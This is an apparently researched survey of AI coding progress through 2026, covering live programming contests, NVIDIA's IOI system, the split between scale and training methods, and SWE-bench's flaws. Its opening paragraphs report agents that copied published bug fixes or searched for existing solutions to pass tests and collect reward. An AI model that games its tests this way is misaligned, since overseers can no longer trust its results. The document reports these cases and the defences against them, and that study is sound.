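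An agent can also look for an existing answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that downloaded the published fix for a bug and copied it into their own solution, which passed the tests and earned the reward. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every coding model in one set of tests searched for existing solutions when a task was hard, even though the researchers had removed them.

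Better tests can catch more wrong fixes, but models do not write them reliably. In Rajan's audit, 62% of the tests that a model wrote to block wrong fixes also rejected the correct fix. Rajan filtered these out by running every new test on the correct fix, and obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. Xiaomi prepares its training environments to keep solutions out, has models try to exploit the environments, and audits the agents' behaviour throughout training.

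Another approach replaces the tests with a program verifier, which checks a proof that a program meets a formal specification for every input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports that this kind of reward raised a model's score on DafnyBench, a set of verification tasks, from 66.1% to 93.5%. The method adds an integrity audit that can withhold the reward even when the verifier accepts a proof. It also needs a formal specification, which was an obstacle for the deductive systems of the 1970s too.

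## Live contests against the best human programmers, 2025 and 2026

Since mid-2025, several companies have run AI systems on contest problems while the contest was going on. The problems hadn't been published before, so memorized solutions can't explain the scores. When the organisers' own judge graded the programs, weak tests can't explain them either.

Live contest rules limit time and submissions, but a company can run its model on far more hardware than a contestant has and generate thousands of programs for every few it submits. Most companies have not disclosed how much computation they used or what it cost, so their results show what a system can do in a few hours but not whether it was cheaper than a person. OpenAI also sponsored the AtCoder finals in which it competed. This probably had little effect on the scores, because the judging is automatic, but a sponsor could influence the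 format or the choice of problem.

### Three contests in 2025

In the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, the finalists had ten hours to solve one optimization problem. According to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won with about 1.81 trillion points, about 9.5% more than OpenAI's system, which came second with about 1.65 trillion. Contestants had to use identical hardware from AtCoder and wait five minutes between submissions, though the hardware rule can hardly have covered the computers that ran OpenAI's model. The system worked without human help for the full ten hours. OpenAI did not reveal which model it used, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

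At the 2025 IOI, OpenAI entered an online track for AI systems with the same time and submission limits as the students. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that OpenAI's entry outscored all but five of the 330 human contestants. The year before, o1-ioi, a model trained for the contest, had reached only the 49th percentile. In 2025 OpenAI used several general reasoning models, the best of which had recently reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

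OpenAI and Google DeepMind both attempted the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, under slightly different conditions:

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Best university team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 12 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Contestants | GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model | An advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Three students sharing one computer |
| Place | On site, in an AI track | Online | On site |
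| Time | Five hours | Five hours, starting ten minutes late | Five hours |

OpenAI's system received the problems in the same PDF form as the teams, and the ICPC's local judge graded its programs alongside theirs. According to a company statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition*, the system solved 11 problems on its first submission and the hardest on its ninth, for a total of 20 submissions for 12 problems. The winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, made 21 submissions for the 11 problems it solved, according to the scoreboard of the ICPC (2025). It solved its last problem two minutes before the end and submitted nothing for problem C, which the second- and third-placed teams did not solve either.

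The ICPC breaks ties by total time, including a 20-minute penalty for each wrong submission to a problem that the team later solved. Google DeepMind (2025) gives Gemini's total as 677 minutes for ten problems. The University of Tokyo had the lowest total among the teams that solved ten, at 1,116 minutes, so Gemini would have placed second among the university teams.

OpenAI said that it used no special test-time system, but both of its models wrote solutions and the experimental one chose which to submit. The company does not appear to have published how many programs the models wrote. An OpenAI researcher confirmed, in an update to a post by the programmer Willison (2025), that the models could run their code but had no internet access.

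The 2026 ICPC World Finals have not taken place, so no AI system has attempted them. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates as 15 to 20 November 2026, but the ICPC now lists the finals for 4 to 9 April 2027.

### ALE-Agent wins an open contest

On 14 December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI came first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, ahead of 804 human contestants. The four-hour contest was open to ordinary AtCoder users, so the field was broader and on average weaker than at the World Tour Finals.

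The problem involved machines that produced apples, machines that produced those machines, and so on. A program had to plan 500 steps, choosing which machines to upgrade and in what order. Early choices mattered a great deal because production compounded.

A common method for such problems is simulated annealing. The program makes a random change to its plan and keeps the change if the plan improves, but sometimes keeps a worse plan to avoid getting stuck. Changing one step at a time works badly here because, if a plan is built around the wrong type of machine, almost every small change towards a better type makes the plan worse at first. The problem's author expected contestants to compare many rough plans and then refine the best ones. ALE-Agent instead had the annealing rebuild large parts of a plan at once. It used a greedy method, which always takes the step that looks best at the moment,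 and assigned value to machines that were not yet running.

The runner-up also used large changes. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, thought ALE-Agent's advantage came from a greater variety of greedy rebuilds. Hiroomi Nochide, the problem's author, had expected language models to do badly because a good greedy method requires insight from experiments. After reading the logs, he still thought people were better at that part. He attributed the win to the amount of trial and error combined with the models' reasoning.

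ALE-Agent called GPT-5.2 2,654 times and Gemini 3 Pro 2,119 times, about 20 calls a minute in total. It tested many programs in parallel, had the models summarize what had worked, and used the summaries in the next round. The total cost was about $1,300. Contest results are rarely disclosed in this much detail.

This was ALE-Agent's best result by a clear margin. Its results across all contests correspond to a rating of 2592, which would rank 66th among active users. An earlier version placed 154th and 21st in two contests in spring 2025. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* explains why short contests suit such an agent. In four hours, a person may revise a program a dozen times, while a model can make about 100 revisions and the agent can generate hundreds or thousands of candidates. The 2025 version struggled in two-week contests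 and on problems poorly suited to simulated annealing.

### The AtCoder finals of July 2026

A year after Dębiak's win, OpenAI came first in both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a heuristic problem intended to favour people, which makes it unlikely that sponsorship biased the contest in OpenAI's favour. Dębiak wrote in 2025 that "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)". In 2026 he guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to estimate.

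In 2025 OpenAI's models were not good enough to enter the algorithm division. In 2026 its system solved all five problems within the seven hours. It scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). None of the 12 human finalists solved problem C or problem E.

The system solved A, B and C quickly, but D took about three hours and several failed attempts, and E took even longer. The order of difficulty was different for the human finalists, none of whom solved C, though at least one solved D. Dębiak saw the system's slow successes as a qualitative change, saying that earlier systems had either found a solution quickly or failed.

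Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system as a model plus a small program for using more computation at test time. The model had no internet access and was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release. He said OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier. OpenAI does not seem to have published how much computation the system used, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the margin came from the model and how much from hardware.

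A small test from November 2026 gives some idea of what released models can do by themselves. It used a problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved in a Codeforces contest on 21 November. In the problem, two players each have a set of pieces of various sizes. On each turn, a player may attack an opposing piece with one of their own, which removes the smaller piece, or both if they are equal. The program must work out who wins. The contestant who solved the problem also won the contest, and had spent the 39 minutes before his correct submission on it.

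NetEase's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes a test that gave the problem to three models five days later, without internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15.5. Both programs matched a brute-force program on 10,000 small cases and each other on six large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to write a brute-force program to check its idea, but the testers had turned off its tools, and it returned no solution.

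Codeforces did not judge these programs, and contestants had two hours to solve seven problems. The result is still a clear advance on June 2025, when Zheng and colleagues found that most models rated below 1500 on problems about games.

### How NVIDIA built its IOI system

NVIDIA's system is the best documented in these contests. Ficek and colleagues describe its training data, training and search, and report its scores after each stage.

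The team started with 22,000 problems from online practice sites and from 16 families of contests over two decades. An automated system packaged each problem with its tests and reference solutions. The team kept a problem only if known correct programs got the expected score and known incorrect ones failed. It removed the IOI 2025 problems from the training data, but they could still have been in the base models' pretraining data.

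The team trained two models. The small one has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for any one token, and the large one has 550 billion and uses 55 billion. Both first learned by imitating worked solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model than the small one. The small model trained on 1.2 million of these solutions and the large one on about 478,000, with more for the harder problems. In some examples, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved an earlier solution, as the models would later have to do in a contest.

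The team then used reinforcement learning only on the small model, because it would have cost too much for the large one. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, and a program earned a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. The team kept the version from step 39, after about 40,000 attempts, compared with more than five million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The last stage, GenCorrect, runs while the system is solving a problem. In each of five rounds the model writes up to 200 programs and the system submits ten. To choose them, it starts with the program that looks most complete, then repeatedly adds the one whose highest similarity to any program already chosen is lowest. For example, it would pick a candidate with similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 to two chosen programs over one with 0.9 and 0.2. It then groups all the programs around the ten chosen ones and submits one from each group.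 AlphaCode compared what programs did on test inputs, whereas GenCorrect compares their text, so two differently written versions of the same method can use up two submissions.

The system uses the judge's scores to write the next round's prompt. The IOI keeps a contestant's best result on each subtask, even if the results come from different programs. Suppose a problem has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points, and one program solves only the first and another only the second. The system then has 50 points, and it next asks the model to pick one unsolved subtask, here the third. The prompt also includes earlier programs chosen for their total score or their progress on the unsolved subtasks. The model may reuse their ideas or start again.

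These are the scores on IOI 2025, out of 600:

| Stage | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one program per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After imitation | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | – |
| GenCorrect, first round | 361 | 344 |
| GenCorrect, five rounds | 468 | 502 |

The gold threshold was 438.3 points. Imitation added 150 points to the small model's score, reinforcement learning added 11, and GenCorrect added 177. The gain from reinforcement learning was small because the training run was short and the task was hard, with a single reward having to cover up to 255,000 tokens of reasoning.

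GenCorrect's first round already benefits from having ten submissions instead of one. The next four rounds added another 107 points for the small model and 158 for the large one. Those rounds included both new programs and feedback from the judge, so the scores don't show how much the feedback alone helped. The ICPC 2025 results suggest that detailed feedback helps. The judge there reports only whether a program passed, and the large model improved from just 9.0 problems to 9.6, with no gain after the second round.

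### NVIDIA's run at IOI 2026

For IOI 2026, held in Tashkent in August, the team used only the large model and made three changes:

- **A better teacher.** GLM-5.2 scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on IOI 2025 and wrote shorter answers. Learning from it raised the large model's one-program score from 304 to 356.
- **Lower precision.** Storing the model's parameters as 4-bit numbers, with some other changes to how it ran, lowered that score to 317 but made the model 3.7 times as fast. The team accepted the loss because GenCorrect needs many programs within the time limit.
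- **A larger last round.** The model wrote 1,000 programs in the fifth round. It also wrote generators for test inputs and a script for scoring the programs' behaviour on them, and the system submitted the ten highest-ranked programs.

The system worked on the problems during the official contest, before their public release. It had the contestants' five hours on each of two days, no internet access, and 50 submissions per problem, at most one a minute. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best of the 386 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. (Raxmatullayeva (2026), in *From code to reasoning*, gives the number of contestants, and Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) names the winner.)

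The run was not an official entry, and the IOI did not supervise it. The result therefore depends on NVIDIA's account of the conditions, and NVIDIA was free not to publish a bad result. The hardware was also far beyond a contestant's. NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 chips at a time. Running all of them for the full ten hours would take 7,600 chip-hours, or more than 1,200 for each of the six problems. The system could write as many as 1,800 programs per problem. Ficek and colleagues say that the system and the contestants did not have equal resources.

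In five runs on the same problems after the contest, the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.7 points, with a range from 495.0 to 545.8. The lead over the best human was therefore not just the result of one lucky run, although the weakest run would have finished slightly behind Xu. The live score was within this range, so it is unclear whether enlarging the last round helped.

### How contests have responded

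After ALE-Agent's 2025 results, AtCoder worked with Sakana AI to introduce new rules on the use of AI in its contests. Sakana AI said the heuristic contests should remain a place where people can enjoy competing with one another and learning. At the 2026 finals, the organisers offered a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen to anyone who finished first and beat the AI, but they gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards instead. Understanding AI judged that this was probably the last time people had a realistic chance of beating the top systems.

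Others involved in the contests have been more welcoming. Nochide called ALE-Agent a formidable rival but expected the technology to be very useful to people. Bill Poucher, the ICPC's executive director, said that Gemini's result would help define the AI tools and academic standards that the next generation needs.

The Japanese contest ISUCON, in which contestants have eight hours to make a web service run faster, places no restrictions on AI. In earlier years its organisers limited the number of parts in the problem because they thought nobody would get through more. *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* (whywaita, 2026) explains that for 2026 they assumed contestants would have coding agents, so they set a much larger problem. It was a photo-sharing service that already ran on five servers and had users in three regions, with network delays between the regions.

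## How much came from scale and how much from training methods

OpenAI has published little about how it built the system that won at AtCoder, so the evidence on what drove the improvement since 2021 comes mostly from smaller experiments. Separating "scale" into its parts makes these experiments easier to compare.

### Five kinds of scale

- Parameters: Codex had 12 billion. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion for any one token.
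- Training data: Codex's further training used 100 billion tokens of Python.
- Pretraining compute: this is the arithmetic a computer does while the model learns to predict text. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives the usual approximation, 6 × parameters × tokens. For Codex's training on code, that comes to about 7 × 10^21 operations.
- Reinforcement learning compute: the model has to write millions of attempts before it can learn from them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 GPU-hours.
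- Test-time compute: a system can draw more samples, reason for longer or revise its programs.

Training methods are everything other than scale: the objective, the reward, the choice of examples and the order of the stages. Some changes involve both scale and training methods. For example, adding Python files to the training data increases the amount of data and also changes what the model learns.

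The share of a gain credited to scale can depend on whether the model size or the training method changes first. Suppose an old method scores 10% with a small model and 20% with a large one, while a new method scores 10% and 40%. Changing both the model and the method adds 30 points. If the model grows first, scale adds 10 points and the method adds 20. If the method changes first, it adds nothing and scale adds all 30. DeepSeek saw this in practice when its reinforcement learning did not improve the small models it tried first but did improve larger ones.

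### Experiments that changed one thing

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, from 12 million to 12 billion | Codex's training data | 2.0% to 28.8% of HumanEval |
| Further training on Python | A 12-billion-parameter GPT model | 0% to 28.8% of HumanEval |
| Samples, from 1,000 to a million | AlphaCode's largest model | 16.9% to 31.8% of validation problems |
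| Training objective, labels and smaller changes | AlphaCode's 1-billion-parameter model | 15.2% to 21.5% of validation problems |
| Reinforcement learning | CodeT5 | 2.0% to 2.2% of APPS |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, in stages | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Codeforces rating of 2029, against 1134 with ordinary fine-tuning |
| Selection of programs | The o1-ioi model | Codeforces rating from 1807 to 2214 |

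AlphaCode's results allow a rough comparison of how much better training and larger models each reduced the number of samples needed. Without the improved training, the 1-billion-parameter model needed 100,000 samples to reach 15.2%. With it, the model would have needed about 4,000, or roughly 25 times fewer, judging by its scores at 1,000 and 10,000. A model 41 times larger needed about 20 times fewer samples to match the small model's score at 100,000 samples, and nearly 100 times fewer to match its score at a million.

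NVIDIA's experiments are the best recent guide, because Ficek and colleagues measured the small model after each stage on three sets of problems:

| Stage | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| After imitation | 46.7% | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Imitation provided most of the gain on all three. But the small model imitated a stronger one, so it also benefited from that model's scale and training. After both stages, the small model scored slightly higher on the IOI with one program per problem than NVIDIA's large starting model, which has 18 times as many parameters. Once the large model had also learned by imitation, it led by 13 points out of 600 with one program per problem and by 44 points with 200 programs, so size helped more when more programs were sampled.

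### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

Reinforcement learning usually raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds (pass@1), but researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems that were previously out of reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a common test, in which the model gets the same large number of attempts before and after training. If it then solves problems that it never solved before, it has gained ability. If only pass@1 rises, training has mostly made the model more likely to use solutions it could already find.

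Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on each attempt, and training raises the first chance to 60% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They compared trained models with their starting versions on mathematics, code and problems with images, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were ahead with one attempt, and the starting models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 new ones:

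| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model could solve about 43 fewer of the new problems than it could before, when given 256 attempts at each. After step 150, pass@1 rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, so part of the later decline may have come from training too long on a small set of problems.

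Yue and colleagues also tested two coding models. Coder-R1 has 7 billion parameters and had trained for 832 steps on about 12,000 problems, and DeepCoder has 14 billion parameters. They report that the pass@k curves crossed for code as they had for mathematics. They also compared Coder-R1 with its starting model on LiveCodeBench problems 400 to 450. The starting model solved 23 and Coder-R1 solved 20. Both solved the same 19, so Coder-R1 had gained one problem and lost four. That difference could easily be chance, but the large overlap fits the view that training mainly made solutions the starting model could already produce more likely.

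Two further checks supported the same conclusion. The starting model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, although this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues also made the trained model's output more random, in case it had become too repetitive, but the trained model still fell behind the starting model.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its starting version at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitation can bring in new ways of reasoning and that current reinforcement learning does not. But R1 had itself gained a great deal from reinforcement learning, so while the experiment shows that a small model can learn new things from a teacher, it doesn't show how the teacher learned them.

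#### Evidence for new ability

In an early reply, the ProRL project trained a model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL's gains on letter puzzles that the starting model did badly on, but points out that such projects train on large mixtures of problems, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned and why.

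Sun and colleagues therefore used puzzles that no model could have seen. They invented a programming language for a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A 4-billion-parameter model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and solved none of them.

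Ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward also failed, because the model never wrote a passing program and so had no reward to learn from. For about 100 steps, Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of tests its programs passed, before returning to the pass-or-fail reward. Fewer than 1% of the programs were correct for about another 450 steps. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the trained model solved the whole family of problems.

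For practical purposes, this is strong evidence of a new ability. The starting model had failed in all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below 0.03%, and solving a typical puzzle by sampling would have taken thousands of tries. The same method failed completely on a harder family of puzzles.

Another experiment trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. The model practised skills one at a time, such as handling gravity or a moving box. Its success rate on problems that combined two of these skills rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. It still solved almost none of the problems with a different kind of motion, such as a ball that repeats its path exactly.

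#### Retesting the crossings

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, questions how often the starting model really overtakes the trained one. The points on a pass@k curve all come from the same samples, so two curves can cross by chance and stay crossed. Yang compared the models problem by problem and counted a crossing only if the trained model was clearly ahead with few attempts and clearly behind with more.

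Only one of nine public models met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for running many tests. The nine included four models that Yue and colleagues had used for mathematics. The other crossings could still be real, since Yang estimates that one of these comparisons had only a 14% chance of detecting a real crossing.

A larger test used 1,060 new mathematics problems and allowed much longer answers. The figures give the trained model's lead in percentage points:

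| Trained model | Lead with one attempt | Lead with 128 attempts | Clear crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

On 542 short programming tasks with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, DeepScaleR and ProRL did better than the starting model on a single attempt and never fell clearly behind it with more attempts. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, both did worse at every number of attempts up to 64, because the limit cut off more of their answers than of the starting model's.

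Yang also found that training can help on one problem and hurt on another that was equally hard for the starting model. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Training improved results on hard problems on average, and the losses came from the 2% to 3% of solvable problems on which the trained model settled on one wrong answer.

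Some of Yang's results support Yue and colleagues. In four training runs with GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell behind its starting version when both were allowed about 200 attempts, and it stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained by imitation stayed ahead of the starting version throughout.

#### What the dispute means for code

Most of the measured gain seems to come from models using existing ability more reliably. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), four reinforcement learning runs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score from 58.5% to between 78.0% and 84.2%, although their prompts came from mathematics, the web and chat. This adds indirect evidence, because a model that improves this much at code without being trained on coding prompts probably had much of the skill already. Still, Sun and colleagues' puzzles show that reinforcement learning can add ability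 when the reward gives a model some way to start.

Greater reliability can also make longer tasks possible for users who lack good tests. If a program needs ten correct steps and a model gets each one right half the time, the model succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Without good tests, a user could not have found the one correct program in a thousand.

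None of these studies tested models as large as the ones that won contests in 2025 and 2026. The two 7-billion-parameter models in Yang's larger test showed no clear loss, so the losses in small models may not carry over to large ones.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Another way to divide the credit is to ask how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made an estimate of this kind in 2024, when researchers had few benchmarks that stayed useful for more than a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

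capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Llama models, from Meta, gave an average k of 0.168, because the models within each family differed in compute but shared a training recipe. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

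exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The plausible range is wide, from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement, mainly because the three families gave different values of k. The central estimate is higher than the one from 2024.

Leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year in total, so better algorithms account for a little over half of the growth. The estimate for algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or roughly a fifth to nine-tenths of the total. "Algorithms" here covers everything except training compute, including better data. It also includes the benefit of longer answers, since the formula has no term for test-time compute.

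Ho and colleagues found that capability grew about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration. Both connect the change with reasoning models, although o1 came out five months after that date. The date is only approximate, because the method for finding such changes gives many false alarms.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms even more of the credit, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that Anthropic has confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post notes that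 because the claim covers only "most" of the models, the largest may have used more.

A budget of 10^26 operations is still about 14,000 times the compute used to train Codex on code. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Laboratories need it to test new methods, so some progress credited to algorithms also depended on a lot of compute.

Many improvements also help only in large training runs. Transformers, the design behind current language models, have a greater advantage over the older LSTM networks as scale increases. The advantage of models like DeepSeek-R1, which use only some of their parameters for each token, also grows with scale. Ho and colleagues assume in their formula that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but they did not have enough data to test this.

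*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found so many large-scale methods because their compute was growing. With a fixed supply, they would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. They might instead have found better uses for small training runs. If so, the sixfold figure applies to a period of rapid compute growth, and algorithms might not have improved as fast without that growth.

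### A rough division by period

The estimates below are for gains on contest problems. Parameters, data and compute (including extra samples) count as scale, and everything else counts as methods. The estimates are judgements based on the experiments above, and their ranges are wide.

| Period | Share due to methods | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to mid-2022 | About a quarter | A tenth to a half |
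| Mid-2022 to mid-2024 | About half | A fifth to nine-tenths |
| Late 2024 to 2026 | About two-thirds | A third to nine-tenths |

The best evidence for the first period is CodeT5's gain on APPS. A larger model and more code accounted for 58% of that gain, and a better pretraining objective and reinforcement learning accounted for the other 42%. The estimate of scale's share for the period is lower than 58% because much of AlphaCode's score came from sampling.

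The estimate for the middle period is the least certain. The companies behind the leading models published few comparisons that changed one thing at a time, so the estimate relies on Ho and colleagues' figures for general capability.

Since late 2024, training in stages has raised DeepSeek's Codeforces rating by almost 900 points without a larger base model. This training also produces longer answers, and the share of progress due to training methods depends on whether those answers count as method or scale. The estimate counts them mainly as method, because extra computation without the training helped GPT-4o much less on AIME. Counting them as scale, along with the heavy sampling in live contests, would lower the share to about a third.

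## From contest problems to software engineering, 2023 to 2026

The gains described so far were on contest problems, which leave out most of what a software engineer does. A contest problem comes with an exact statement and a set of tests. The contestant starts with an empty file, and no one needs the program after it has been judged.

A working programmer usually changes software that other people wrote and still depend on. The request may describe only a symptom, or leave out something the requester thought obvious. The change must not break anything else, and colleagues have to be able to understand and alter it years later. Other programmers often review the change before it is merged, and it may have to withstand deliberate attacks. Tests cover some of this, but a change can pass every test and still be hard to maintain or open a security hole.

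### One issue from report to patch

Django is a widely used Python framework for building websites. Its users reported an issue titled "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None". This function checks a username and password when someone logs in, and None is Python's value for something missing. A site can have several ways of logging in, such as an access token, and Django tries them in turn, so it could call this function without a username. When that happened, the function searched the database for a user who could not exist.

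OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the patch that Django accepted. Getting from the report to such a patch takes several steps:

1. The programmer finds the right place, which is one function in one file among thousands.
2. They read what the function does before the database query. If it gets no username, it looks for one under another name, because some sites identify people by email address or some other field.
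3. They add two lines, which make the function stop if the username or the password is still missing.
4. They write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, for example by calling the function without a username and counting the database queries.
5. They run the project's existing tests and submit the change as a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers review before merging it.

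The position of the two lines matters. If they came at the top of the function, Django would reject users whose site passes an email address instead of a username, because the function would stop before looking for the address. In the accepted patch, the check comes after that step. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to recall the patch, the model got the condition exactly right but put it at the top, though it called its version approximate. The issue's title contains no warning about this mistake, so a programmer would have to notice it in the code or find it when an existing test failed.

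### How SWE-bench is built and graded

SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in 2023, builds each task from an issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the pull request that resolved it. The model receives the text of the issue and the whole project as it was before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the second passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards. The score is the share of tasks for which every test passes.

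In the Django example, the first set could check that a call without a username makes no database query, and the second could check that people can still log in with an email address.

SWE-bench is closer to real work than a contest because the model has to find its way around a large project, but the changes are often small. In a sample examined by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the human patches changed about 17 lines on average. The model also doesn't have to answer a reviewer's questions or maintain the code.

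OpenAI found that many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. Some tests rejected correct fixes, some issues were too vague, and some tests failed because of how the test environment was set up. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one, and kept 500. These became SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI presented in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software issues.

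These are leading scores on SWE-bench and the tests that followed it:

| Date | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | SWE-bench | About 2% (Claude 2) |
| Early 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 40% to 52% |
| August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% |
| 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier |
| 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | About 99% |
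| October 2026 | DeepSWE v1.1 | 77.9% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

The first two rows are not directly comparable, since removing unfair tasks would have raised the scores by itself.

### Flawed tasks and remembered patches

By early 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It audited 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The rate for the whole benchmark is lower because OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for o3, but those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, and its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

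The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required a detail missing from the issue. One issue is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working fix fails if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests covered more than the issue did. One pull request for SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems. The SWE-bench task describes only one of them but tests all three.

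GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter named edit_only, which was not explicitly required in the issue. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce an accepted patch or the exact wording of an issue for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one Django task when given only the task's number.

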